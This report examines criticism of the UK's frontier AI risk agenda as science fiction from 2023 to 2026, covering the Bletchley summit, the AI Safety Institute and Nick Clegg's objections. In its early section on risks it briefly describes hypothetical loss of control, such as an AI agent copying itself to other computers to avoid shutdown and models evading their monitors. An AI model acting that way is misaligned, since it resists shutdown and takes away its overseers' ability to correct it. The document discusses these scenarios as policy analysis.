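# Criticism of the UK's Frontier AI Risk Agenda as Science Fiction, 2023 to 2026

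## What the UK's frontier-risk agenda is and what it means to call it science fiction

In 2023 the UK government began to prioritise severe risks from the most advanced AI systems. It hosted an international summit on these risks at Bletchley Park and set up a state body to test new models. The Labour government that took office in 2024 promised a law to bind the companies that build these systems. These measures make up the frontier-risk agenda. Critics in industry, civil society and the press soon called it science fiction. Some meant that the dangers were imaginary, others that ministers were neglecting existing harms or that the focus on these dangers benefited large AI companies.

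The government also used the phrase "science fiction". Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, wrote the foreword to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the testing body. In it, she conceded that some AI risks were "contentious and polarising", then quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing at Bletchley: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

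### The risks in question

The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI*, published before the 2023 summit, used the term "frontier AI" for general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In 2023 these were mainly large language models, which learn to predict text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, falls outside the definition because it does only one kind of task. Because the definition depends on the most advanced models of the day, a model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in 2026, and statements about what frontier AI cannot do go out of date quickly.

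Misuse means people using AI to do harm. In PoliticsHome's *Britain can become a leader in AI safety*, Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, gave the example of designing biological and cyber-weapons. On a smaller scale, AI systems had already helped to create computer viruses that change over time to escape detection, a task that used to take experts a long time.

Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. For example, an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks on its own) might copy itself to other computers when its operators try to shut it down. The UK government also described a slower route, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or better, and later find they cannot take back control of those decisions.

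Societal harms, such as biased decisions, disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs, arise from AI in ordinary use. Clifford described one in evidence to MPs, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Government researchers had shown summit delegates a model that gave less ambitious advice when cues in the question suggested that the person asking was working class, though nobody involved meant harm. As officials observed in the discussion paper, a biased model is also behaving in ways its developers did not intend, so societal harms are not fully separate from loss of control.

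Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. The term describes how bad an outcome is, whatever its cause, so it could cover a pandemic that terrorists engineered with AI or machines that took power and kept it. UKTN's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce* (2023) reported the first steps of the new policy alongside experts' warnings that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. Much of the agenda covers far less drastic risks. A cyber-attack that closes hospitals for a week would be severe but far from existential, and an argument against the prospect of extinction does not address it.

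### From the taskforce to Andy Burnham

Safety was not the policy's main aim at first. In April 2023, ministers announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, whose job was "accelerating the UK's capability" in the technology, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. On 18 June, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of the annual *State of AI* report, as chair and made safety research a key focus of the months before the summit.

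The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, Sunak turned the taskforce, by then called the Frontier AI Taskforce, into a permanent AI Safety Institute (AISI). Hogarth remained chair. The Institute's founding paper set out four areas for early testing: abilities that could help malicious users, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of a model's safeguards, and abilities that could lead to loss of control. The Institute was not a regulator and would neither certify models as safe nor decide whether companies could release them.

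Labour won the general election of July 2024 under Keir Starmer, and its first King's Speech followed on 17 July. A King's Speech, which the government writes and the monarch reads out at the start of a session of Parliament, sets out the laws the government plans to introduce. The Hansard Society's *What is the King's Speech?* explains that ministers may also introduce bills the speech left out. Labour promised a frontier AI bill with binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models.

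On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister in the summer of 2026, two years after his landslide election win, and Andy Burnham replaced him on 20 July (Lawless, 2026, *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade*). Within two days the new ministers faced questions in the House of Lords about the break-up of the Institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*).

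Much of the argument took place in Parliament, including through select committees and private members' bills. A select committee is a group of MPs or peers that investigates a subject, takes evidence and publishes findings. The government usually has 60 days to reply to a Commons committee, according to the UK Parliament's *Select Committees*. A private member's bill is a law proposed by an MP or peer who is not a minister. Without government support, it has no realistic chance of progress, according to the Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019).

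### Three claims in one phrase

Critics who call the agenda "science fiction" may be making an implausibility claim, a displacement claim or a capture claim, and they have often made more than one at once. Officials also combined objections in one sentence of the 2023 discussion paper, where they recorded that many experts thought loss of control very unlikely and that some thought the focus on risk distracted from present harms. These objections are separate, and different evidence bears on each.

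The implausibility claim is that the feared events cannot happen, or will not happen soon enough to matter for policy. Someone who thinks AI will never escape human control has a reason to stop funding research on the question, while someone who expects the problem in forty years has a reason to wait. The claim may also be true of loss of control but false of misuse.

Ministers never presented the worst case as likely. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described humanity losing control of AI completely as "the most unlikely but extreme risk". Officials had also acknowledged that the AI agents of 2023 failed at most tasks, often by getting stuck in loops. The government argued that an unlikely disaster could still deserve study. To rebut this argument, a critic has to show that the danger is too improbable or distant to be worth the money, which is harder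 than showing that it is improbable.

If successive models became better at ordinary work but no better at deceiving their testers or helping novices with weapons, that would support the claim that these risks are implausible. The relevant test for misuse compares people who have the model with people who have only a search engine. The UK government admitted in 2023 that studies had not yet made this comparison for biological and chemical weapons. For loss of control, the government said a system must be both disposed to reduce human control and able to succeed against countermeasures. An experiment in which researchers order a model to evade its monitors is therefore evidence about its ability, but not much evidence about its disposition. Incidents outside the laboratory, where nobody gave such an order, would be stronger evidence against the claim. A few years without a catastrophe are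 only weak evidence for it, because even the government thought a catastrophe unlikely.

The displacement claim is that attention to remote risks takes time, money and legislation away from present harms. The government responded in 2023 by dividing the work. Its note on the summit's scope, *AI Safety Summit*, left misinformation, bias and mass automation to existing international processes and to domestic work on AI regulation. Whether that amounted to displacement depends on what happened to the other work. The claim gains support if officials moved from bias to bioweapons, or if ministers shelved a rule on automated hiring because a frontier law took priority. It loses support if the money for frontier work was new and the other work continued as it would have anyway. This is hard to judge because nobody can observe what the government would have done without the Bletchley summit, and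 a government with little interest in regulating bias might have neglected it in any case.

The capture claim is that talk of remote risks serves the large AI companies and lets them shape the rules. Some of the background is undisputed. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that very few companies could afford to train models at this scale, and officials had written that high upfront costs favoured established firms. Expensive safety rules could widen that advantage, and a debate about future machines could reduce scrutiny of the products the companies already sell. Rules that copied a developer's own proposals, or that only a very large company could meet, would be evidence of capture. Measures adopted despite the companies' opposition would be evidence against it.

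Corporate support for the Institute proves less than either side tends to suppose. When the UK government announced the Institute, it published statements of welcome from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company might welcome such a body because it hoped to steer it, because the body had no power to block its products, or simply because it thought the body useful. Personal ties are similarly ambiguous. Hogarth had founded a venture capital fund, and the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* recorded an agreement that included the sale of personal holdings in companies building foundation models. Officials had evidently seen a conflict of interest and acted on it, but this does not show how much influence the industry had by other routes.

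Any one of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. Only the implausibility claim is true if AI will never escape human control or help anyone build a weapon, the Institute runs on new money while regulators pursue bias as before, and the companies gain nothing. The agenda is then a fairly harmless waste. Only the displacement claim is true if the dangers are real and close and the companies receive no favours, but Parliament has time for just one AI law and passes one on frontier models instead of one on automated decisions about welfare benefits. Only the capture claim is true if the dangers are real and today's harms get all the attention they need, but ministers let the biggest developers write safety tests that start-ups cannot afford to take.

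The claims affect each other's weight, because diverting attention from present harms is easier to excuse if the remote risk turns out to be near. But a minister who responds to a complaint about neglected bias with new evidence on bioweapons has not addressed that complaint.

### Judging whether criticism changed policy

The government later removed the word "safety" from the Institute's name, and the frontier AI bill stalled. Both could be responses to the criticism, but governments also change course because of elections, budgets and pressure from allies. Four checks help to distinguish a response to criticism from a change that merely came after it.

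Ministers gave their reasons in speeches, letters and replies to committees, but these are the reasons they wanted people to hear. Politicians rarely admit that they have given way, and they usually present a change of direction as continuity. Kyle, for instance, called the new name "the logical next step" in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. A minister's account therefore deserves more trust when it embarrasses the minister than when it flatters them.

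**The reasons reported from inside government.** Officials and advisers sometimes tell journalists, often anonymously, what the public statement left out. They may want to take credit for a decision or shift the blame for it, so two accounts from people with different interests are much better evidence than one.

A change that came before a criticism cannot be a reply to it, but timing is much weaker evidence that a later change was a reply. The renaming came fifteen months after the Bletchley summit, and the governing party changed in between, so it could have had many other causes.

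Whether the change gave the critics what they had asked for depends on which claim they were making. People who thought the dangers imaginary wanted the government to spend less effort on them. People who complained that these dangers displaced attention from present harms wanted more work, and usually more law, on those harms. An Institute that stopped studying bias would be moving away from what they wanted, even if its staff never mentioned extinction again. Those who feared capture by the companies wanted rules that the companies could not write for themselves. If ministers delay a law that would bind the largest developers, the first group may be pleased, but critics who thought the companies had too much freedom gain nothing.

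## The Bletchley Park agenda and the government's case for it

Critics accused the Bletchley Park summit of dwelling on remote dangers, while officials insisted that it also covered present harms. The government published its plans for the summit and summaries of the roundtables, so outsiders can check what delegates discussed on 1 and 2 November 2023 and why ministers chose those subjects.

### What the delegates discussed

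In its note on the summit's scope, the UK government defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and reducing harms from AI, including psychological, economic and unintended harms. But it focused the summit on misuse and loss of control because the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7 were already working on other harms.

The UK government published the programme on 16 October. It was broader than the note, with eight roundtables planned for the first day, four on risks and four on what to do about them.

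| Subject | Roundtables on 1 November | Matters for discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 1 | Threats to biological and cyber security from current and next-generation models |
| Unpredictable advances | 1 | Sudden leaps in ability as developers build larger models, and ways to forecast them |
| Loss of control | 1 | Whether and how very advanced AI could escape human oversight |
| Societal harms | 1 | Election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality |
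| Policy responses | 4 | What developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do |

Loss of control had one of the eight sessions, as did societal harms. The agenda was less balanced than this suggests, because the four sessions on policy dealt mainly with frontier AI. The one on developers, for instance, was about "responsible capability scaling", which means tightening safety precautions as models become more capable. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants found misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability particularly pressing. It also records disagreement about which risks should come first, and a view among participants that current harms needed the same energy and urgency as those at the frontier.

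On the second day, Sunak met a smaller group of governments and companies to discuss testing new models, while other ministers held three more roundtables. According to the UK government's summaries in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), these roundtables covered international priorities up to 2028, next steps for cooperation, and the opportunities from AI. None was about loss of control. In the session on next steps, some ministers worried about disinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) in the many elections due the following year.

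Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired the first day's session on loss of control, which reached some sceptical conclusions. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summaries, the group thought existing models were fairly easy to control, since they needed a human to prompt them and generally failed at planning over time. The group thought these models posed no existential risk and was unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control, but it found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future models. It also raised the possibility of pausing some frontier development.

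Officials appear to have taken the phrase about insufficient evidence from their own briefing. *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, published by the Government Office for Science the week before, used almost identical words. Its next sentence was that many experts considered such a threat highly unlikely. The roundtable summary omits that sentence, and readers learn only that AI researchers were actively discussing the question. The summary was less cautious on this point than the government's own analysis, although it did include the doubt about whether such systems were possible.

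Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired the session on societal harms. Its members described the risks in the language of extinction, as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". They wanted governments to make better use of existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property, and to give citizens a say in how public bodies use AI.

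The group on misuse was more restrained, concluding that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, and similar models made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people, and that the danger would grow as models improved and spread. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the session on unpredictable advances, where participants pointed out that a developer cannot withdraw an openly released model that later proves dangerous.

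In the policy sessions, delegates asked for more than the British government was offering. In the session on developers, chaired by Donelan, the technology secretary, they concluded that company safety policies were no substitute for government standards and regulation. In the scientists' session, led by the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, they wanted companies selling AI to have to prove it safe. They also called for off-switches that nobody could remove.

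After the summit closed, Sunak interviewed Elon Musk on stage in London, and their conversation did more to suggest science fiction than the official programme did. Kinnard (2023), in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, reported that they discussed whether AI would remove the need to work, and off-switches for humanoid robots that might turn on their makers. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described the interview as representative of the summit because both emphasised long-term risks. British television viewers may have had a different impression. Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, observed that driverless cars and possible cures for cancer had dominated prime-time coverage.

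### Sunak's speech of 26 October

In the last week of October the government released three papers on AI risk, and Sunak drew on them in a speech at the Royal Society. The main one was a discussion paper on frontier AI, which officials said was not a statement of government policy. In it, the government devoted a section each to societal harms, misuse and loss of control, noted that experts disagreed about how much AI would add to biological threats, and called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, a companion paper that drew on intelligence assessments, judged that by 2025 generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones.

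In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) listed dangers including chemical and biological weapons that are easier to build, fraud, and child sexual abuse. He put loss of control last and described it as the least likely. He then quoted the statement in which hundreds of AI experts had ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but immediately added that people did not need to lose sleep over it and that some experts thought it would never happen.

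Sunak argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be incredibly serious if the worst did happen, and because many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of it. The second reason was weaker, since a company may have commercial reasons to make its products sound powerful, and anyone making the capture claim would be suspicious of the warnings. But Sunak also said the public should not rely on the companies "marking their own homework", because they were the only people testing the safety of AI and were competing to build the best models quickest. He said only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

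Sunak concluded from this that the government should set up a state testing body but pass no new law. He said his reluctance to regulate was a matter of principle, because his government favoured innovation, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

At the summit, Sunak's emphasis shifted a little. He again warned against alarmism, Kinnard reported, but said there was a case for believing that AI might pose a risk on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and thought the summit was a very good idea and well executed. But in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he wrote that Sunak's message had faltered in one area, the balance between existential and practical risks. Martin thought Kamala Harris,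 then US vice-president, had handled that balance better by leaving no doubt that Washington was focused on practical measures.

### Clifford's argument for urgency

Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, told MPs on 8 November that the government had to examine frontier AI immediately (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He began with the cost of training models. OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million on training GPT-4, and Clifford expected the company and its rivals to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much, or $600 million to $6 billion each. He said he could think of no comparable moment in his twelve years of investing in new technology.

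He then argued that spending more produces more capable AI models, but that nobody can predict which abilities they will gain. The UK government had explained the reasoning in its discussion paper. Researchers had found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall predictably as developers add computing power and data. These patterns, which they call scaling laws, let developers forecast how well a larger model will predict words. Developers had no such rule for particular skills, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software, and users had often discovered abilities in a finished model that its developers had not expected.

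Clifford called the autumn of 2023 "the calm before the storm" because the new models were only months away and companies would by default make them available to a very wide range of people, some of whom might wish the country harm. He also rejected the distinction between short-term and long-term risks, since 2024 was not far off.

Finally, Clifford argued that the companies' own tests would not be enough in future. He thought OpenAI had acted responsibly in testing GPT-4 for six months before its release, mostly with its own staff. But private companies, he said, did not know enough about the most serious biological and cyber threats to test for them, because governments held that knowledge. OpenAI had also been able to take its time because it had no significant rival selling a similar chatbot. Competition would put pressure on companies to test for less time, since they would have no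 customers for a model until they released it.

The case for urgency rested almost entirely on models that did not yet exist. When an MP asked about China's position on testing, Clifford said that the risk of misuse from "today's models" was "relatively low". He said it was still an open question whether a model could help someone carry out a large-scale cyber-attack or plan a biological attack from beginning to end.

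Near the end of the session, the MP Stephen Metcalfe asked whether machines might become sentient. Clifford replied that the question greatly interested science-fiction writers but made no difference to the harm a machine could do. He said that someone killed by a robot or unfairly rejected by a hiring program would not much care whether the machine had feelings. He did not expect AI to match humans across all fields within a year or two, though he said some very intelligent people in the industry thought it possible within the decade.

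He also answered the capture claim. The MP Katherine Fletcher worried that safety rules might become so expensive that only big developers could comply. Clifford called this a huge risk and said it was the reason for putting the burden on the companies that build the largest models. A small firm using one of those models would not have to test it. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that rules would crush start-ups, but it does less to address whether large companies would influence the tests. The burden on those companies was in any case voluntary.

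### What the summit produced

Sunak (2023) named four results in his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*: a joint statement on the risks, an expert report, an agreement on testing and a series of further summits. He said they would "tip the balance in favour of humanity".

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the joint statement, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration begins with the everyday uses of AI in housing, employment, health and justice, and calls fairness, privacy and bias "critically important" issues. It then turns to frontier AI's potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. It does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". New Zealand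 joined in October 2024. Clifford told MPs that the declaration was not a treaty and created no formal obligations. Its value was diplomatic, because governments with very different views of AI had agreed on what frontier AI was and that it carried risks.

The expert report had a more lasting effect. Sunak modelled it on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to lead it and asked participating countries to nominate experts without large commercial interests. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024 and presented the full report in Paris in February 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. A second edition followed in 2026 with the support of more than 30 nations, according to Security Management's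 *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. That edition covered deepfakes as well as biological weapons and cyber-attacks.

The testing agreement was the outcome closest to Sunak's and Clifford's argument, but it was weaker than their descriptions suggested. Ten countries and the European Union took part, along with nine companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. (The official list has ten names because Google and Google DeepMind appear separately.) Sunak spoke of a landmark agreement to test new models before release. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests before and after release, and governments said what they would "plan" to do. No company promised to delay releasing a model that failed the tests. Clifford acknowledged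 to MPs that the companies could in theory "walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had agreed in good faith.

The agreement covered societal harms as well as national security. In practice it gave the Institute a way to ask for access to models, and before the summit three leading developers had already agreed to provide some. Officials did not ask for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone who has them can use to run it. Clifford said the Institute needed to test each model in the form the public would use.

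South Korea and France agreed to host the next summits. Clifford told MPs that both had accepted them as AI safety summits, but by the time France held its meeting in February 2025, it was called the AI Action Summit. Participants at Bletchley also left several stronger proposals for these later meetings. They had discussed putting the companies' voluntary commitments into law, requiring developers to prove some models safe before release, and having governments test models during training.

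Gill, writing for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, considered the results narrow but close to the most anyone could have expected two weeks earlier. Kinnard called them "arguably modest". Both judgements seem fair, given that ministers arranged the meeting in a few months and never aimed for binding rules.

### How much of the case rested on forecasts

The argument for public testing is the strongest part of the government's case, because it holds even for someone who finds the idea of human extinction absurd. Companies lack the secret knowledge needed to judge whether a model would help an enemy state or a terrorist. They also have less reason than the public to be careful. In the discussion paper, the UK government compared them to polluters, who bear only part of the damage they cause and so spend too little on preventing it. Nobody had yet established standards for testing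 frontier models, and it made sense for a government to help develop them. The cost was also modest, since Emran Mian, the senior official who appeared with Clifford, put the Institute's funding at £100 million over two financial years, with a promise to continue at that level until the end of the decade.

Clifford's timetable was less well supported. His spending figures came partly from rumour and were inconsistent. Days before the summit, he had written in PoliticsHome of 100 times more investment in the next generation of models, but he told MPs it would be between 10 and 100 times. His general prediction that developers would spend far more still had some basis, since the leading companies had raised the money and were arranging the computing power.

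The claim that more spending will lead to more dangerous models is harder to defend. Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts words, and a model can become much better at that without becoming useful to someone trying to grow a pathogen in a laboratory. Officials knew that the evidence for sudden new abilities was in dispute. A researcher whose work they had cited told the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, that the idea of "emergent abilities" had fed the fear of an existential threat, and that the cited research offered a different perspective. Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford professor of electrical engineering, objected more generally in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023) that extrapolation is so inexact that its results are often no better than random. The AI Security Institute could only settle such questions by testing models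 once they existed, as it later did for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which compared them with PhD-level experts on laboratory protocols.

Unpredictability also supports less than Clifford wanted it to. If nobody could predict what the models of 2024 would be able to do, nobody could say that they would be dangerous. That uncertainty is a good reason to examine the models before release, but a weaker reason to prioritise them over harms that people were already suffering, and choosing a summit topic in the summer of 2023 meant setting priorities.

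Forecasts of more distant dangers were weaker still. In the discussion paper, officials cited some surveys of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave human-level AI a better than 10% chance by 2035. They also reported criticism of the surveys and noted that many researchers, perhaps most, did not expect AI to match humans generally within twenty years, and that earlier predictions of imminent breakthroughs had often failed. Loss of control on the scale Sunak mentioned would require AI far beyond the models of 2023, so this part of the case depended on multiplying a low probability by an enormous harm. Someone who doubts that anyone can estimate such a probability has little reason to accept the result.

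Martin cited a precedent from his own field, where governments had sincerely warned a decade or two earlier of a "Cyber 9/11", a single catastrophic attack through computer networks. By his account, the threat proved close to non-existent, and preparing for it drew effort away from the flaws in ordinary software that let criminals and hostile states steal data on an industrial scale. He feared the same could happen with AI. This version of the displacement claim is more serious than a complaint about the agenda, because it comes from a supporter of the summit and describes a diversion that had already happened. However, one precedent cannot show that AI would follow the same course, and Martin thought that some monitoring of existential risk was necessary.

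The government answered the charge that its frontier agenda diverted attention from present harms by arguing that others were dealing with them. Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that regulators already had powers over data protection, medicines and competition, and that the gap was in the safety of frontier models. Sunak argued against legislating because nobody can write good laws for what they do not understand, but this reasoning applied only to frontier AI. For other AI, ministers relied on Mian's argument that regulators had not shown a need for new powers.

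Greg Clark, the committee's chair, found that half of the arrangement inadequate. Government bodies were supposed to publish details of the algorithms they used, under a voluntary standard intended to make bias easier to detect. Clark said only six reports had appeared in more than a year, and Mian accepted that the standard needed further work. Mian did not know whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop deepfakes from disrupting an election, and said officials were still considering the question. Harris had announced that the American safety institute would issue technical guidance to regulators on matters including discrimination by algorithms, but Mian could not yet say whether the British institute would do the same.

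These answers are stronger evidence that the government neglected present harms than that its frontier agenda displaced work on them. The King's Speech of 7 November 2023, the day before the hearing, contained no AI bill, so a law on frontier models had not displaced one on biased algorithms. Mian cited the Online Safety Act, which had just become law, and bills on digital competition and data protection as evidence that Parliament was still updating regulators' powers. Clifford added that AI outside the frontier mostly made familiar harms larger, so regulators needed more staff and skills rather than new powers. Clark accepted that regulators might have the powers they needed, but said it was "worth checking that rather than assuming it".

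## Nick Clegg's charge that Bletchley spread fear of a distant apocalypse

Nick Clegg, a former UK deputy prime minister and Liberal Democrat leader, attended the Bletchley Park summit as Meta's president of global affairs. He called the summit worthwhile but worried that speculative dangers would crowd out more immediate ones. He later said the summit had frightened the public.

### What Clegg said in 2023 and 2024

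Clegg had played down talk of extinction months before the summit. In July 2023, the month Meta released its language model Llama 2, he told BBC radio's *Today* programme that the hype had run ahead of the technology. He said many warnings of existential threats concerned models that "don't currently exist". Fortune (2023) quoted him describing these hypothetical systems as having "some autonomy and agency" and being able to think for themselves and reproduce. The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’* (2023) reported him saying that Meta's own models fell far short of that and were in many ways "quite stupid".

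At a London event just before the summit, Clegg compared fears of AI to the "moral panic" over video games in the 1980s, and to earlier panics about radio and the bicycle. According to Hogg (2023), in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*, he also complained of a "Dutch auction", meaning that critics were competing to describe the most outlandish disaster. He said people had predicted ten years earlier that self-driving vehicles would replace every truck driver by 2023, yet the United States had a shortage of drivers.

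Clegg returned to *Today* on 1 November, the first day of the summit. He called the meeting a "worthwhile endeavour" but did not want "proximate challenges" to be "crowded out by a lot of speculative, sometimes somewhat futuristic predictions" (Forrest, 2023, *AI could be used to interfere with 2024 elections, Nick Clegg warns*). His main example of a nearer problem was interference in the 2024 elections, which he wanted government and industry to start working on together "right now".

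Clegg made his sharpest criticism the following year, in a public conversation at Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute. The transcript, *Can Democracy Survive the Pace of Technology?*, is undated, but the event almost certainly took place in September 2024. A journalist in the audience asked about Australia's newly announced plan to keep children off social media, and Clegg mentioned the recent riots in Britain.

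Clegg said he had asked Sunak and Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, whether two days of constant news about the dangers of AI had made an imaginary voter, Mrs Miggins of 56 Orchard Close, keener on the technology or "more terrified of it". His answer was that she was a lot more worried than before. He said safety work was important, but ministers also had to make the case for AI, and they could not do that by talking only about "some distant apocalypse, which might happen". He also said the technology was much more stupid than people thought, describing language models as "guessing machines" that took in vast amounts of data and predicted the next token (a word or part of a word) in response to a prompt.

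Calling Clegg's position the science-fiction objection is a paraphrase. He did not use the words "science fiction" in the Chatham House conversation or in the remarks that Forrest and Hogg reported, and neither journalist applied the label to his view. The closest he came was "futuristic predictions" and a joke about tabloids printing pictures of a scary robot with glaring red eyes. The label suits what he said about machines that think for themselves, but fits his worry about neglected elections less well.

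### How far the dangers were implausible

Clegg made the implausibility claim in a mild form. He argued that the feared systems did not exist and that current ones were too crude to resemble them, but he conceded with the words "which might happen" that dangerous AI could come.

Few people at Bletchley would have disagreed with Clegg about the current models, and the roundtable on loss of control took much the same view. The disagreement was about the next few years, on which Clifford had based his case for urgency. Clegg did not offer a rival forecast. He granted at Chatham House that the technology was "evolving fast", which weakens any argument that later models will be safe because current ones are stupid.

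The phrase "guessing machines" accurately describes how language models produce text, but knowing the method is not enough to judge how capable a model is. A system that guesses each line of a computer program well enough has written a working program. Clegg's better evidence was that the models "hallucinated", or gave false answers, because this is a fault in their output and testers can measure whether it becomes rarer.

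His argument also left out most of misuse. The machine he described in July 2023, with a will of its own and the ability to copy itself, belongs to the loss-of-control scenario, but a criminal can use a model that has no will. A model that is often wrong is less useful to someone trying to make a pathogen, but that protection shrinks as the model improves. Sunak had put weapons and fraud ahead of loss of control in his speech the week before the summit, and Clegg's remarks about autonomous machines did not address either threat.

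The comparison with moral panics is weaker than the example of the truck drivers. People have feared some technologies for no good reason, but they feared asbestos and leaded petrol too little, so past fears don't show whether fear of AI is justified. The prediction about truck drivers was at least about AI, made by people who thought they understood it, and it got the date wrong. That is a good reason to distrust confident timetables, including Clifford's, though a prediction that hadn't come true by 2023 may still come true later.

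### What the summit might have crowded out

When Clegg made the displacement claim in November 2023, he was worried about other harms, chiefly election interference. At Chatham House he was more concerned about lost benefits. He thought political leaders should be explaining what AI could do for medical diagnosis, teaching and Britain's poor productivity, and that every Whitehall department should be working out how to use it. By 2024 he mostly wanted the government to be more enthusiastic about AI, while many others who made the displacement claim wanted it to do more about bias or surveillance.

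Dowden answered Clegg's 2023 version of the charge on the same day. He told the BBC that Clegg was "absolutely right to highlight" the threat to elections and that the summit would discuss it that day. He said there was "a range of different buckets of risks", the first of which contained societal risks such as bias, disinformation and deepfakes, according to The New Daily's *Meta warns AI could interfere with 2024 UK elections*.

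Dowden's reply was fair to anyone who thought the summit would ignore elections, since one of the eight roundtables on the first day covered societal harms. But Clegg had complained about proportion, and Dowden did not say how much time speculative dangers deserved. By putting societal risks first, he also gave them more prominence than the government's note on the summit's scope, which had left misinformation to other international processes. A week later, officials were uncertain about the Electoral Commission's powers, which supports Clegg's view that a near-term problem needed more work but does not show that the summit had caused the neglect.

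By Clegg's own account, the problem then turned out smaller than expected. He told the Chatham House audience that it was "striking how little effect AI has had at a systemic level" on the 2024 elections so far. He also mocked the previous winter's "breathless predictions" that AI would upend democracy, though he had been among those urging preparation for it. He cited an MIT review that agreed with him, but warned that this could change overnight, with the American election still to come. The episode complicates the case for putting near risks ahead of remote ones, because forecasts of harm in the next twelve months can also fail, and governments have to prepare before they know which ones will.

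The story of Mrs Miggins is harder to assess because Clegg offered no polling. British coverage of the summit was more mixed than he remembered, if Gill's account of prime-time television was right. But Sunak's advice not to lose sleep over extinction may well have alarmed someone who had never considered the possibility. Even if the summit did frighten people, that would be a fault in how ministers presented the risks and would be weak evidence of how large the risks were.

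### Regulating uses instead of models

Clegg told *Today* that it made more sense to regulate the "use cases" of AI than to manage the technology itself "through the statute book". A law on use cases applies to anyone who uses AI for a purpose such as screening job applicants or diagnosing patients, whichever model they choose. Frontier model laws regulate the developer and can apply before anyone has used the model.

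At Chatham House, Clegg described Meta's own version of the same principle. The company's systems were supposed to treat a piece of misinformation the same way whether a person or a machine had produced it, because the harm came from its spread. The approach also has clear advantages for a legislature, because MPs know more about elections and hospitals than about neural networks, and a rule about hiring does not go out of date when the software changes. Clegg later cited the European Union's AI Act as an example of the opposite approach. The European Commission had proposed it before ChatGPT existed, and legislators then added generative AI to a bill designed for something else. He called the result a "dog's dinner", according to *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (Constantin, 2026).

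Rules on how AI is used do much less to prevent the dangers that dominated Bletchley. Making a biological weapon is already a crime, and someone prepared to commit it will not be deterred by another rule about AI. If a system acts against its own operators, a rule on how they may use it comes too late. So Clegg's remedy is enough only if those dangers are remote, and he had barely argued that misuse was. The dispute was also somewhat theoretical in November 2023, because Sunak had already said he was in no hurry to legislate.

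### Meta's interest in open release

Meta released the weights of Llama 2 so that others could download the model and run it on their own computers. Most of its American competitors kept their weights private and charged for access through an API, which let customers' software send questions to a model on the developer's machines.

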